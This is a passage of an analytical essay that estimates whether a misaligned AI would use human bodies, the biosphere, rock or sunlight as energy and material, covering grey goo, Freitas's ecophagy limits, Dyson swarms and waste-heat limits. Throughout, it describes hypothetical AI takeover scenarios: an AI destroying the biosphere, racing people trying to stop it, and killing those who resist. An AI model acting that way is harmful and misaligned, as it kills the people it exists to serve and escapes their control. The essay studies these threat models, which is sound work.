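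For children under seven, Cole gives much lower values per kilogram, but these seem to come from a slip: he multiplies each child's share of adult weight by the total for an older child instead of the total for an adult. It is simpler to apply the adult figure to the combined weight of humanity:

4.2 × 10¹¹ kg × 9.1 MJ/kg ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ J

The Earth intercepts as much energy from sunlight in 22 seconds as all human bodies hold in chemical energy. Calculating from the carbon in those bodies, at wood's 39 MJ per kilogram of carbon, would give 14 to 16 seconds, which is too low because fat releases more energy per kilogram of carbon than wood does. At the 2013 rate, the world would use as much energy as human bodies hold in about two and a half days. Human bodies hold about one part in 5,600 of the energy in all living things.

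Cole's conclusion bears on the harvest claim because prehistoric hunters, like an AI, had to consider the return on their effort, and large animals gave them a better one. The muscle of one man would feed a band of 25 for about half a day, while a horse would feed them for more than three days and a mammoth for 60. People were also as clever as the hunters and could fight back or plan an escape. Cole therefore doubts that prehistoric people hunted each other purely for food when bigger and easier prey was available, and he proposes social motives instead. He allows that they may sometimes have eaten people who had died of other causes.

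### Bodies against the demand of today's data centres

Present AI systems run on electricity in data centres, so data-centre demand is a natural yardstick. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025, only part of it for AI. It expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030.

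Burned in power stations at 40 per cent efficiency, all human bodies would yield

3.8 × 10¹⁸ J × 0.4 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁸ J ≈ 425 TWh.

That would run the data centres of 2025 for about ten and a half months, or those of 2030 for less than half a year, and then the fuel would be gone. Existing solar panels produce as much in about 74 days. To supply the 485 TWh every year, an AI would need some 1,600 square kilometres of panels, slightly more than the area of Greater London.

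At 40 per cent efficiency, the rest of the biosphere would yield about 2.4 million TWh, enough to power data centres for 4,900 years at the 2025 level of demand. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that demand rose by 17 per cent that year. If it kept rising at that rate, data centres would use up the whole amount in about 43 years. The IEA's projection to 2030 implies slightly slower growth, and nobody can extend either rate over four decades with any confidence.

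In a paper described by Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar exploration, Laughlin and co-authors estimate that artificial computing now uses about 35 gigawatts, equivalent to about two ten-millionths of the sunlight the Earth receives. If growth continues, they expect computing to need more power than the biosphere in roughly a century. An AI economy of that size would soon use up any stock of living fuel and would have to rely on a continuous source such as sunlight, or on a far larger store.

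### Living people as a power source

In the film *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep people alive in pods and draw power from their bodies. The idea still turns up in discussions of AI. *How might a misaligned Artificial Superintelligence break up a human being*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how an AI might turn a person into usable energy. The commenter titotal suspected the poster was mixing this up with the film, and said the film's idea made very little sense as physics.

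The numbers bear this out. A person eats about 8.4 MJ of food a day, according to Schramski and colleagues, and gives it off again at a rate of about 100 watts, nearly all as heat. For 8.2 billion people that makes about 820 gigawatts, which sounds useful until one tries to turn it into electricity. An engine can do so only by exploiting a difference in temperature, and the difference between a body at 37°C and a room at 20°C is small. With temperatures in kelvin, the theoretical limit is

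(310 − 293) / 310 ≈ 5.5 per cent,

or about 5 watts per person. Real devices would get much less. If the machines burned the food in a power station instead, they would get about 39 watts from it and could dispense with the people.

Putting people to work on generators would be a little better. A fit adult can keep up about 75 watts on a pedal generator for an eight-hour day, which makes 0.6 kilowatt-hours. A square metre of solar panel produces more than that on an average day, without needing food. The person would have to eat about twice as much, because muscles turn only about a quarter of the extra food into work.

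Schramski and colleagues report that supplying food takes 15 to 30 per cent of the energy the world uses. That is between 350 and 700 watts for each person, on top of the sunlight on the fields, to deliver about 100 watts of food. An AI that kept people alive for power would use much more energy than it got back, though it might have other reasons to keep them, such as their labour or knowledge.

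### From burning to fusion to the conversion of mass

Burning releases only a tiny fraction of the energy in matter because it rearranges the bonds between atoms without changing their nuclei. A more capable AI might be able to release energy from the nuclei too. It would then get vastly more energy from a human body, but also from almost anything else.

Fusion joins light nuclei into heavier ones. One of the best fuels is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that makes up about one in every 6,500 hydrogen atoms in nature. A man of 66 kg contains about 6.6 kg of hydrogen, and so about 2 grams of deuterium. If a reactor fused all of it, along with the products that can react further, it would release about 680 gigajoules (GJ, a billion joules), over 1,100 times the energy released by burning the whole body.

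Sixty litres of ordinary water contain as much deuterium as a human body. Water is about 11 per cent hydrogen by weight and a body about 10 per cent, so water is a slightly richer source per kilogram, and it is easier to process. The oceans hold some 3.5 billion times as much deuterium as all human bodies. Fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would release as much energy as the Earth intercepts from the Sun in nearly three million years.

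The Sun fuses ordinary hydrogen, which is far more plentiful than deuterium but reacts much more slowly. Nobody has a design for a power station that could do this. Such a station would turn about 0.7 per cent of the hydrogen's mass into energy and get about seven million times as much energy from a body as burning it would.

The last step is to convert all of the mass to energy, according to Einstein's formula *E* = *mc*². One suggestion is to feed matter into a very small black hole, which in theory would radiate its mass away as heat. This is a guess about the distant future, since nobody knows how to make or feed such a black hole. If it worked, one adult would yield about 5.9 × 10¹⁸ joules, more than burning every person on Earth would release.

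| Process | Energy from a body of 66 kg | What would yield the same |
|---|---|---|
| Burning | 0.6 GJ | 17 litres of diesel |
| Fusion of the deuterium | 680 GJ | 60 litres of water |
| Fusion of all the hydrogen | 4 million GJ | 60 litres of water |
| Complete conversion of mass | 5.9 billion GJ | 66 kg of anything |

Living matter loses its advantage as an energy source as technology improves. An AI that could only burn fuel would get more energy from a human body than from rock, which doesn't burn. If it had a fusion reactor, sea water would be a better fuel than a body. If it could convert mass completely into energy, it would get the same amount from a kilogram of human body as from a kilogram of gravel.

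It also makes Soares's test easier to pass. If a body yields only 600 MJ, an AI could easily use more energy than that to find and catch one person, but if the body yields ten billion times as much, the AI would almost always come out ahead. But all human bodies together make up only about one part in 14 trillion of the Earth's mass, so the AI would have no reason to start with them for energy.

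## Whether living matter would be used first because it is easy to reach

An AI that needed material quickly might still start with living things because they are within reach. Coal lies under rock and the carbon in air is very dilute, but a forest stands on the surface. It is rich in carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and its chemical energy could supply some of the energy needed to process it. A builder with few machines and no solar panels, ranking materials by their net return per hour of machine time, could sensibly prefer this small stock to a much larger one that it could not yet extract.

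The case for using living matter first is stronger if the machines copy themselves. A population that keeps doubling benefits greatly from an early start, and a machine that could use leaves as raw material would find them almost anywhere on land, without needing a mine. People call this scenario "grey goo".

### From grey goo to ecophagy

Eric Drexler, the engineer who made molecular nanotechnology widely known, warned in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that artificial "plants", with leaves no better than the solar cells of the day, could crowd out real ones. He also warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could eat anything, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The artificial plants would kill by taking the light, so only the bacteria would use living things as material.

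Fourteen years later, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas quantified the idea in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He called it ecophagy, the consumption of an ecosystem as feedstock by self-copying machines, and described biomass as "a valuable ore to be mined for carbon and energy". Rock has plenty of silicon and aluminium but almost no usable energy. Natural radioactivity in a cubic metre of rock gives off less than a millionth of a watt, while the machines he had in mind would need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre of machinery. He estimated that the living matter on a square metre of land holds about 100 MJ, ten times what a day's sunshine delivers there, the same ratio Soares remembered.

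Freitas overstates how much richer in carbon living matter is than rock. He takes living matter to be 23 per cent carbon and rock 0.032 per cent, a ratio of about 700. Larger estimates of the carbon in the crust imply 0.2 to 1.2 per cent, which lowers the ratio to between about 20 and 115. He also sets aside any petroleum deep underground because there is no oxygen there to burn it. The lack of oxygen would stop a microscopic machine operating in the rock, but a well could still bring the petroleum to the surface.

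### What would slow the machines down

Freitas first works out how fast the machines could multiply if nothing got in their way. If a machine takes a time *τ* to build its own mass, a population that starts with mass *M*₀ grows as

*M*(*t*) = *M*₀ e^(*t*/*τ*)

He thinks 100 seconds is about the shortest plausible copying time for a machine that can digest any kind of living tissue. Going from one microscopic machine to as many as the biosphere's carbon could supply would take about 76 times that long, or just over two hours. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes to divide, and they eat a much narrower diet.

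Most of the paper explains why the real time would be longer than two hours. Growth is slower if each new machine has to be complete before it starts work. It is much slower if only the machines at the edge of a spreading patch can reach new material, because the population then no longer grows exponentially. Machines drifting on the wind from a single place would need nearly a month to reach the whole planet, though Freitas doesn't consider this a firm limit, since they could start from many places at once.

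The supply of elements could also slow the machines. The designs Freitas considered contain far more sulphur than living things do, and waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower. Silicon would have to come from soil or rock. He expects a designer could avoid most of these shortages by choosing other materials. Oxygen would not run short, because burning everything alive would use only about 0.5 per cent of what the air holds. Very slow machines would also have to outpace plant regrowth, which would mean removing between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's biomass every year.

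The tightest limit is heat. Building things releases waste heat, and the Earth's surface warms until it radiates the extra energy away to space. In Freitas's simple model, machines that gave off about 10¹⁶ watts, or 6 per cent of the sunlight the Earth intercepts, would warm the planet by about 4°C. He chose 4°C because he thought climate monitoring would detect that much warming immediately. If each kilogram of machine produces 100 MJ of waste heat, as he assumes from Drexler's estimate for processes not designed to save energy, converting living matter into machines would take about 20 months.

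If the machines could warm the planet by 19°C, he finds that heat would begin to slow their growth once they weighed 50 million tonnes in total, about an eighth of the weight of all human bodies. The remaining 17 or so doublings would together take seven months instead of half an hour.

This removes much of the advantage of easy access. Nearby feedstock speeds up the machines' growth only while that growth is limited by how fast they can collect material. In this example, that stage ends when they have converted a hundred-thousandth of the living matter on Earth. After that, they would have to wait for the planet to cool, so a feedstock that took longer to collect would delay them little or not at all.

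The 20-month figure covers only the last doubling, while the seven-month figure covers the whole period in which heat limits the rate of conversion. That period is about twice as long as its last doubling, so by the second measure the conversion that warms the planet by 4°C would take just over three years.

### Whether the biosphere could pay for its own conversion

The 100 MJ is the heat given off for each kilogram of finished machine. The machine also contains chemical energy of its own, which has to come from somewhere. Freitas assumes machines built largely of diamond-like carbon, and making diamond from carbon dioxide stores about 33 MJ in each kilogram. If living matter is the only fuel, and a kilogram of dry wood supplies 19 MJ, then a kilogram of machine takes

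(100 + 33) / 19 = 7 kg of dry biomass.

Those seven kilograms contain 3.5 kg of carbon. If the machine is pure carbon, it keeps one kilogram and the other 2.5 kg leave as carbon dioxide. The machines could therefore turn only about a seventh of the biosphere's dry weight, or some 160 billion tonnes, into copies of themselves. Freitas also doubts that chemical energy alone could complete the conversion, though he doesn't do this calculation. His reason is that diamond is more energy-dense than the tissue it would come from. He adds that life would lose the carbon in any case.

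If the machines gave off less than about 5 MJ of heat per kilogram, living matter would hold enough energy to turn all its own carbon into diamond, and the supply of carbon would become the limit. The next table combines this budget with the times that Freitas calculates for the last doubling.

| Waste heat per kg of machine | Dry biomass needed per kg of machine | Last doubling at 4°C of warming | Last doubling at 19°C of warming |
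|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ | 7 kg | 19 months | 4 months |
| 10 MJ | 2.3 kg | 2 months | 12 days |
| 1 MJ | 2 kg | 6 days | 28 hours |
| 0.1 MJ | 2 kg | 14 hours | 3 hours |

The times in the first row imply a total of 5 × 10²³ joules, which is more energy than living things hold. That total is 100 MJ for each kilogram of the 5 trillion tonnes of living matter in Freitas's estimate. But the 100 MJ is what it takes to build a kilogram of machine, and he expects the machines to weigh at most 23 per cent as much as the life they consume. He also calculates that burning the whole biosphere would release only 10²³ joules, a fifth of the implied total. Even that figure is too high, because he multiplies the energy of dry wood by the weight of wet organisms, and because the later census by Bar-On and colleagues found half as much carbon. A better figure is 2.1 × 10²² joules, about one twenty-fourth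 of the implied total.

Machines that used only living matter could therefore destroy the biosphere in far less than the estimated 20 months. If they gave off heat at the rate that warms the planet by 4°C, they would finish in less than three weeks. They would turn only a seventh of the dry matter into machines and burn the rest, so the word "conversion" overstates how much they would get out of it.

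Turning all the carbon in living things into machines at 100 MJ per kilogram would take about 73 ZJ, and more than two thirds of that would have to come from outside the biosphere, most likely from sunlight. An AI that could collect that much sunlight would no longer need living things as fuel. They would be useful only for their carbon, and the air contains more carbon than they do. Making a kilogram of machine from carbon dioxide takes 133 MJ of outside energy, not counting the energy needed to filter the air. Using wood instead saves less than a third of that, bringing the total to about 95 MJ, because the wood supplies 39 MJ along with its carbon.

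Using plants for energy would put an AI at most about 40 days ahead, because a solar panel on average land takes about that long to deliver all the energy held in the plants it replaces. This head start would matter more to an AI that had no way yet to collect sunlight, and it could matter in a race against people trying to stop the AI. It would be a very small gain for an AI that expected to go on building for centuries.

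### Machines that feed on the seabed, the air or rock

Freitas also considered machines that would grow on methane instead of living matter. He estimated that methane deposits on the seabed along the edges of the continents hold 10,000 to 20,000 Gt of carbon, around ten times or more his figure for the carbon in all life. Machines could combine the methane with carbon dioxide dissolved in the water, but this yields only about 0.5 MJ per kilogram of carbon, so they would grow slowly unless they brought oxygen down from the surface. He worried that a large population might grow there unseen and then come ashore.

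Airborne machines could run on sunlight and build themselves from the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air, of which carbon would be the scarcest. Freitas calculates that such machines could copy themselves in about 20 minutes to 15 hours, depending mainly on their size, and could block out the sky within two days. They would then shade one another, so their numbers would stop doubling and rise at a steady rate. They would use up the rest of the carbon in the air in another 72 days, and would then weigh 840 billion tonnes in total. On his assumptions, this is slightly more machinery per day than plant-eating machines could build at 4°C of warming, and five times as much in total. He puts the carbon in the air at 520 billion tonnes, but the concentration he quotes, 362 parts per million, corresponds to about 770 billion, so the air would have supplied even more than he thought.

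An AI that used rock instead of living matter would be delayed by about a year. Freitas imagines machines made of silicon, aluminium, iron and oxygen that spread over the ground like lichen and run on sunlight. Working across all the world's land, they would take about 2.6 years to build up the same mass as all living things, converting roughly the top centimetre of the continents. For machines that consume the biosphere, he gives 20 months for the same mass, at the same 100 MJ per kilogram.

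Yudkowsky, who commented on a draft of the paper, later used something very like the airborne machines in his own scenario. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, he describes what he regards as a lower bound on how an AI could kill everyone. As in the 2008 chapter, the AI orders proteins by e-mail and gets someone to mix them, but here they eventually lead to an artificial bacterium that copies itself using sunlight and air. The machines in this scenario therefore take their atoms from the atmosphere, even though Yudkowsky also wrote the line about atoms.

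### The dispute over the limits

Freitas concluded that people could detect all of these scenarios early and prepare a defence. Within weeks, the programmer Hal Finney disagreed on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, praised the paper for bringing numbers to a vague debate, but thought the 20-month estimate made no sense. It assumes that the machines work slowly to avoid notice, and he pointed out that people would notice the loss of New York even if the global temperature had risen by only four degrees.

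This objection also applies to AI, because an AI that no longer feared being stopped would have no reason to keep the planet cool to stay hidden. It would limit heat only to protect its machines or the material they consume. Freitas gives the boiling point of water as one likely upper limit, because above it the machines could not use chemistry that depends on liquid water. In his model, the last doubling takes about 12 days at that temperature.

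Finney also thought 100 MJ per kilogram was far too wasteful. He noted that, by the paper's own figures, plants lose only 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon, and that Drexler believed 0.1 MJ was possible in theory. At 10 MJ, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks. Robert Bradbury, who had reviewed the paper before it came out, replied the next day in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (Bradbury, 2000). He agreed that people would notice sooner and said the paper was only meant to set limits. But he expected early machines to be less efficient than living cells, which evolution has been improving for billions of years. He also knew of no evidence that a machine could be both fast and efficient, because the processes that waste the least energy have to run slowly.

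Bradbury has the stronger argument, partly because the figure for plants looks like a mistake. It almost exactly matches the energy that plants store with each kilogram of carbon, so it can't also be the energy they lose. A plant needs at least eight photons to fix one carbon atom. Even with red light, that is about 117 MJ per kilogram, of which the plant stores 39 and loses nearly 80. A machine that loses 100 MJ is therefore not much worse than a plant at its theoretical best. The lower rows of the table could still prove correct, but only if machines can work quickly while wasting far less energy than plants do.

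In *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, a post to another mailing list, Peter McCluskey (2000) argued that the machines could do their damage without releasing most of the heat. He imagined machines that convert a tenth of the living matter they meet and store the rest in a "stomach" for later. Destruction could then spread about ten times faster than the heat limit seems to allow. In his view, the right limit is the least energy needed to disable living things, including the energy to build the machines that do it.

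Killing living things is probably a separate step from harvesting their material. Cutting a forest into small pieces takes far less energy than rebuilding it as machines, but the pieces are only a reserve until machines process them. If an AI quickly cut up forests before it could process them, its reason would have to be something other than an immediate need for the material, such as stopping people from interfering.

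Both critics also objected that detecting such machines would not necessarily stop them. McCluskey gave AIDS, wildfires and military invasions as examples of threats that early warning often fails to contain. One defence the paper proposed was a system of about 10²¹ tiny devices that would inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth roughly once a year. Finney said this system would need far more advanced technology than the attacking machines, which could destroy the world many times over before anybody built the defence.

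Bradbury replied that defenders could start with existing instruments that monitor heat and gases, and that wrecking a complicated machine takes much less energy than building one. He said he had at first found 20 months alarmingly short, but changed his mind after considering what monitoring and prepared defences could do. His answer and the defence in the paper both assume that the two sides have similar technology, which would probably be false if the attacker were an AI far more capable than the people opposing it.

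### Whether anyone could build such machines, or would need to

Nobody has built a machine that can operate in the wild and copy itself from whatever it finds. The evidence that one is possible comes from design calculations and from living things. Bacteria copy themselves from ordinary materials all over the planet, so self-copying at this scale is physically possible. But no organism eats everything, and Bradbury observes that no single organism has taken over the world after billions of years of competition.

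*Molecular Manufacturing* (Freitas, 2006) quotes the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a research group, on what a machine would need in order to build copies of itself from whatever it ate. It would have to move about, protect itself from sunlight and chemicals, carry complete instructions for building itself, break down its food into simple ingredients, and build new machines from them, all in one very small package. The group thought that no accident could produce such a machine, though somebody might one day build one on purpose. These judgements are two decades old, come from people who favoured the technology, and concern human engineers. An AI might find the engineering much easier, but its machine would still have to meet every requirement on the list.

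Drexler himself came to think this approach unnecessary. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), which Freitas quotes at length, he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing could take place in fixed factories whose machinery could not move around, feed on natural materials or evolve. These factories could still produce more factories, so output could grow exponentially without releasing machines into the wild. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler calls systems that don't copy themselves a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture.

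Drexler and Phoenix were writing about safety, but their argument also applies to an AI's choice of raw materials. A factory that can take in purified chemicals doesn't have to digest living tissue, and natural gas would be a much simpler source of carbon than a forest. Efficiency alone would therefore push an AI towards uniform raw materials and away from machines that eat living things. The argument can't rule out free-living machines, since an AI might build them as weapons, and Freitas warns that people might build them even if they were inefficient.

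Freitas had already seen the advantage of uniform material, and thought the greatest near-term risk might come from simple machines that consumed only one energy-rich substance, such as the rubber in tyres or the tar in roads. He estimates that the world's roads contain about 30 billion tonnes of asphalt. That is more than a tonne per metre of road, so the figure must include the stones, which make up about 95 per cent of the weight. The tar alone, which stays in place, would still weigh over three times as much as all human bodies and hold about 16 times their energy.

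### An AI that relied on ordinary industry

Without self-copying machines, an AI would have to gather its materials with lorries, ships and diggers, and human bodies would be one of the worst materials to gather because they are spread so thinly. The people alive today weigh 420 million tonnes in total, or under 3 tonnes per square kilometre of land. Dry plant matter averages about 6,000 tonnes per square kilometre, and a coal seam one metre thick holds about 1.3 million. Even Manhattan's roughly 28,000 residents per square kilometre weigh only around 1,400 tonnes, less than a quarter of the average for dry plant matter.

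Catching people would take more energy than hauling their bodies. A lorry burns about 30 litres of diesel per 100 km, and 20 tonnes of bodies hold as much energy as 5,000 litres, enough in principle to drive nearly 17,000 km. But if the lorry had to collect people one at a time, it would use up the energy in one man, equal to 17 litres of diesel, in under 60 km of searching. A fleet that had to hunt people down could easily use more energy than it collected, so the harvest might fail even Soares's test.

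Mines and forests have none of these problems, and they already supply far more material. Coal mines produce about 9 billion tonnes a year, which matches the weight of humanity every 17 days and the energy in all human bodies every eight or nine days. Coal also needs much less drying than bodies would, and existing power stations can burn it. An AI that specifically needed animal tissue would do better to use livestock, which outweigh people in total and often already live in pens.

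At first, such an AI would also depend on the people whose bodies it might use as raw material, because they run the mines, power stations and ports. Killing them would stop deliveries of better materials and yield only a small, one-off supply of a worse one. Once it had enough robots to do their work, the AI could do without them, but those robots could also dig coal, which is a better source of carbon than human bodies.

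Harvesting human bodies would make most sense if people had already died of something else, because the AI would not have to catch them. Their bodies would still be a poor fuel, with about as much energy per kilogram as household rubbish. Cities throw away around 2 billion tonnes of rubbish a year, which exceeds the weight of all human bodies in under three months. Lorries already collect most of that rubbish.

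## How expansion could kill through land, sunlight and heat

An AI that had no use for human bodies could still destroy people's habitat by covering fields with solar panels and factories, putting collectors in space that block sunlight, or running so much machinery that its waste heat makes the Earth too hot for people. How soon people would die depends mostly on how much industry the AI builds and whether it builds on Earth or in space.

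### What it takes to keep people alive

Human bodies use about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for 8 billion people. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another answer on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would put even this small amount of power to other uses unless it cared about people. But growing the crops that feed people takes far more energy than their bodies use.

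*Normative productivity of the global vegetation* estimates that 3 to 6 Gt C of plant growth goes into the food supply each year. At 39 MJ per kilogram of carbon, that is an average of 3,700 to 7,400 GW. Livestock eat much of it, and much of the rest is stalks and roots. Crops store only a tiny part of the sunlight that falls on them. At 170 watts per square metre, the world's 15.5 million or so square kilometres of cropland receive about 2.6 million GW.

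| Flow of energy | Power (GW) | Multiple of what bodies use |
|---|---|---|
| Used by human bodies | 800 | 1 |
| Stored in plants grown for food | 3,700 to 7,400 | 5 to 9 |
| Sunlight on cropland | 2.6 million | 3,300 |
| Sunlight on cropland and pasture | 8.2 million | 10,000 |

An AI that wanted to keep people alive using few resources could avoid most of this by making food in factories. If the factories turned electricity into food at 20 per cent efficiency, they would need about 4,000 GW, a fifth of the energy people use today for all purposes. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, points out that an AI with a very slight wish to keep people alive might destroy the biosphere and house them in a shelter. The figure of 800 GW is therefore right to within about a factor of five for people in shelters, but thousands of times too low for people who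 live on farmed land under an open sky. Even the light those people need is less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

### Land and plant growth

People already take a large share of what plants produce. Ecologists measure this as the human appropriation of net primary production, the growth left after plants have met their own energy needs. *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* defines this appropriation as the growth that would occur without any land use, minus the growth that remains in ecosystems after harvest. It therefore includes both what people harvest and the growth lost when a field or car park replaces a forest.

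Without human land use, plants on land would have produced new growth containing about 65.5 billion tonnes of carbon a year around 2000. People harvested, burned or prevented nearly a quarter of that growth. Harvest made up slightly over half of the total. Most of the rest was growth lost because farmland and towns produce less than the vegetation they replaced, and fires accounted for about 7 per cent of the total. Other estimates of the total range from 8 to 15 billion tonnes of carbon a year, or 12 to 23 per cent of potential growth, and the low end is close to the harvest alone.

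*Breaching planetary boundaries* (Stenzel and colleagues, 2025) used a vegetation model to map both this appropriation and how far land use has disrupted ecosystems, for every year since 1600. The study counts an area as outside the safe range when appropriation exceeds 5 per cent of natural growth, and at high risk above 23 per cent, according to the *Biointegrity data viewer* from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). PIK's *60 percent of the world’s land area is in a precarious state* reports that, by the two measures together, 60 per cent of the world's land is already outside the safe range and 38 per cent is at high risk. An expanding AI would therefore compete with people for land that is already under strain.

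*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how this competition could kill nearly everyone without anybody intending it. In the story, robots gain legal rights, join the workforce and become the main producers and consumers. In more and more regions, farming becomes less profitable than covering the fields with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines. Food runs short, and pollution that is harmless to machines gets worse. People protest, but they have little money and few votes, and the machines kill those who turn to violence. Most of the rest starve within a few years after farming ends.

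The story is a response to people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone. It doesn't estimate how likely its scenario is or how much land the machines would need, but it does show that the competition claim doesn't require a single all-powerful AI. Ordinary land prices could be enough if machines could outbid people and no government stopped them.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts the world's energy use at 633 exajoules (EJ, 10¹⁸ joules) a year, or about 20 terawatts (TW, a thousand GW). Solar panels of 20 per cent efficiency covering every field on Earth would produce about 530 TW, enough for industry that used 26 times as much energy as the world does now. Panels covering the Sahara would produce almost as much, around 480 TW, because the desert gets more sun, and they would displace hardly any food. Desert land is also cheap, so an AI that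 had to pay for land would probably start there.

Continued exponential growth would soon use up the deserts. If data centres' demand for electricity kept growing at 17 per cent a year, as it did in 2025, they would need the whole Sahara in about 58 years and twice that area less than four and a half years later. The world's other deserts could supply roughly the extra land for that doubling, but the next one would have to take farmland, forest or sea. For expansion to kill by taking land, either it would have to grow very large on the Earth's surface, or machines would have to take good farmland early because it is flat and close to roads and power lines.

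Levin objects in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that explosive industrial growth is unlikely to kill people passively, because they would fight back unless they lost all their power almost at once. His objection is strongest for the land route, since starving people by taking their fields would take at least a growing season and everyone would see it happening. However, resistance may change only how people die, because those who fought for the fields and lost could die in the fighting. Levin himself expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction.

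### Sunlight blocked in space

To get far more power than the Earth receives, an AI could build a Dyson swarm, a hypothetical cloud of collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light. Even a partial swarm could do serious harm by blocking some of the Earth's sunlight. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface, so blocking 1 per cent would remove about 2.4 watts per square metre.

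Two estimates bracket the cooling this would cause. The simpler one comes from Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, who balance the energy the surface gains against the energy it radiates away. A warmer surface radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature in kelvin. If *Q* is the change in heat per square metre and 288 K (15°C) is today's average temperature, the new temperature is

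*T* = 288 × (1 + *Q*/238)^(1/4)

Their formula is meant for added heat, but it works equally well for lost sunlight if *Q* is negative. A loss of 2.4 watts per square metre then gives 0.7°C of cooling. In the real climate, changes in ice and water vapour amplify the effect. A typical estimate that includes them is 0.8°C for each watt per square metre once the climate has settled, which gives 1.9°C of cooling.

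By the second estimate, losing 3 per cent of sunlight would cool the Earth by nearly 6°C, to about as cold as the last ice age. In some climate models, the oceans freeze all the way to the equator at a loss of 6 to 9 per cent. Crops would fail well before that because growing seasons would get too short, even though they would still have over 90 per cent of their light.

A swarm of solar collectors spread evenly around the Sun would dim the Earth by the same percentage of the Sun's light as it captured. To dim the Earth by 1 per cent, it would have to collect almost 4 × 10²⁴ watts, about 190 billion times what people use now. Collectors in low Earth orbit would cause the same dimming while producing only about 350 TW, or 17 times present energy use, because a larger share of them would pass between the Earth and the Sun. Collectors in higher orbits would shade the Earth less, so an AI could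 avoid this if it had a reason to.

A complete swarm would be fatal unless the AI made an exception for the Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares note that leaving a gap would take some effort, because collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth, so the gap would not follow the planet by itself. They also warn that infrared radiation from the collectors "would cook Earth" if the AI didn't aim it carefully.

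If the AI aimed all of this radiation away from the Earth, the planet's only remaining heat would come from its interior, at less than 0.1 watts per square metre. The surface would eventually fall below −235°C, cold enough to freeze the air. People would die before then, because plants would stop growing at once, the air over the continents would cool by about 2°C a day at first, and the world's grain stocks cover only a few months of use.

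If the AI let the heat escape in all directions, the effect on the Earth would depend on where the swarm was. A swarm inside the Earth's orbit would send the planet about as much power as the Sun does now, but as infrared that plants can't use. The Earth reflects less infrared than visible light, so by the simple formula it could warm by up to 27°C, or somewhat less if the upper air absorbed much of the heat. A complete swarm at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun wouldn't block the Earth's sunlight, but it would surround the planet with collectors at about 5°C, radiating inwards as well as outwards. That would add about 340 watts per square metre and warm the surface by some 70°C, enough to justify the word "cook".

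### The heat limit

Waste heat limits any large industry on Earth, not just self-copying machines. In the speculative essay *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) distinguish fossil and nuclear power, which add new heat, from solar and wind power, which redirect heat that was arriving anyway.

At present the added heat is tiny. Balbi and Lingam put it at about 0.04 watts per square metre, against 2.7 for the greenhouse gases people have released. To find how much would make the planet dangerous, take 10°C of warming and the response of 0.8°C per watt:

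10 / 0.8 = 12.5 watts per square metre

12.5 W/m² × 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁵ W

That is about 320 times present energy use, or just over eight doublings, because 2⁸ is 256. The table gives results for the thresholds that Balbi and Lingam discuss. In each range, the lower figure uses 0.8°C per watt and the higher one uses their formula, which leaves out the amplifying effects.

| Warming | Likely effect | Multiple of present energy use | Doublings |
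|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | Possible collapse of ecosystems worldwide | 190 to 520 | 7.6 to 9 |
| 10°C | Heat stress across many species | 320 to 890 | 8.3 to 9.8 |
| 12°C | Large areas too hot for humans and other mammals | 380 to 1,070 | 8.6 to 10.1 |
| 42°C | The planet starts to lose its water to space | 1,300 to 4,400 | 10.4 to 12.1 |

The last row is the least certain, because nobody expects the climate to respond in the same way over such a large change. For the other rows, the choice between the two methods moves the limit by only about one and a half doublings. The oceans would delay the warming by years or decades, so an AI that grew very fast could pass the limit well before the resulting warming appeared.

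Freitas set a stricter limit in an earlier book, *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999). He took 10¹⁵ watts as the most heat that technology could release without seriously disturbing the climate. That is 50 times present energy use and would cause about 1.6°C of warming. He expected microscopic machines to use around 10 kilowatts per kilogram, thousands of times more than a human body does. At that rate, only 100 million tonnes of them could run at any one time. He divided this among a future population of 10 billion and got 10 kg per person.

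His limit is about a quarter of the weight of all human bodies. At the same power per kilogram, machines that warmed the planet by 10°C would weigh about 640 million tonnes, one and a half times as much as humanity. The world makes far more steel than that in a year. An AI with such machines could therefore make the Earth unlivable while using very little raw material.

The same correction applies to his later paper on ecophagy, where he calculated that 10¹⁶ watts would warm the Earth by 4°C. If the calculation includes ice and water vapour, the eventual warming would be nearer 16°C. To keep long-run warming within 4°C, the machines could release only a quarter as much heat, so they would take four times as long to convert the biosphere.

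Freitas also argued that giant sunshades could not get around the limit, because they would devastate plant growth without reducing surface heat much. This seems too pessimistic for moderate amounts of heat. Blocking about 5 per cent of sunlight would offset the 12.5 watts in the calculation above, and plants would lose about the same share of their light. An AI might build such a shade because computers are harder to cool on a hotter planet. But machines can work at temperatures that would kill crops and people, so the AI would have no reason of its own to keep the Earth cool enough for them to survive.

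### How soon growth would reach the limit

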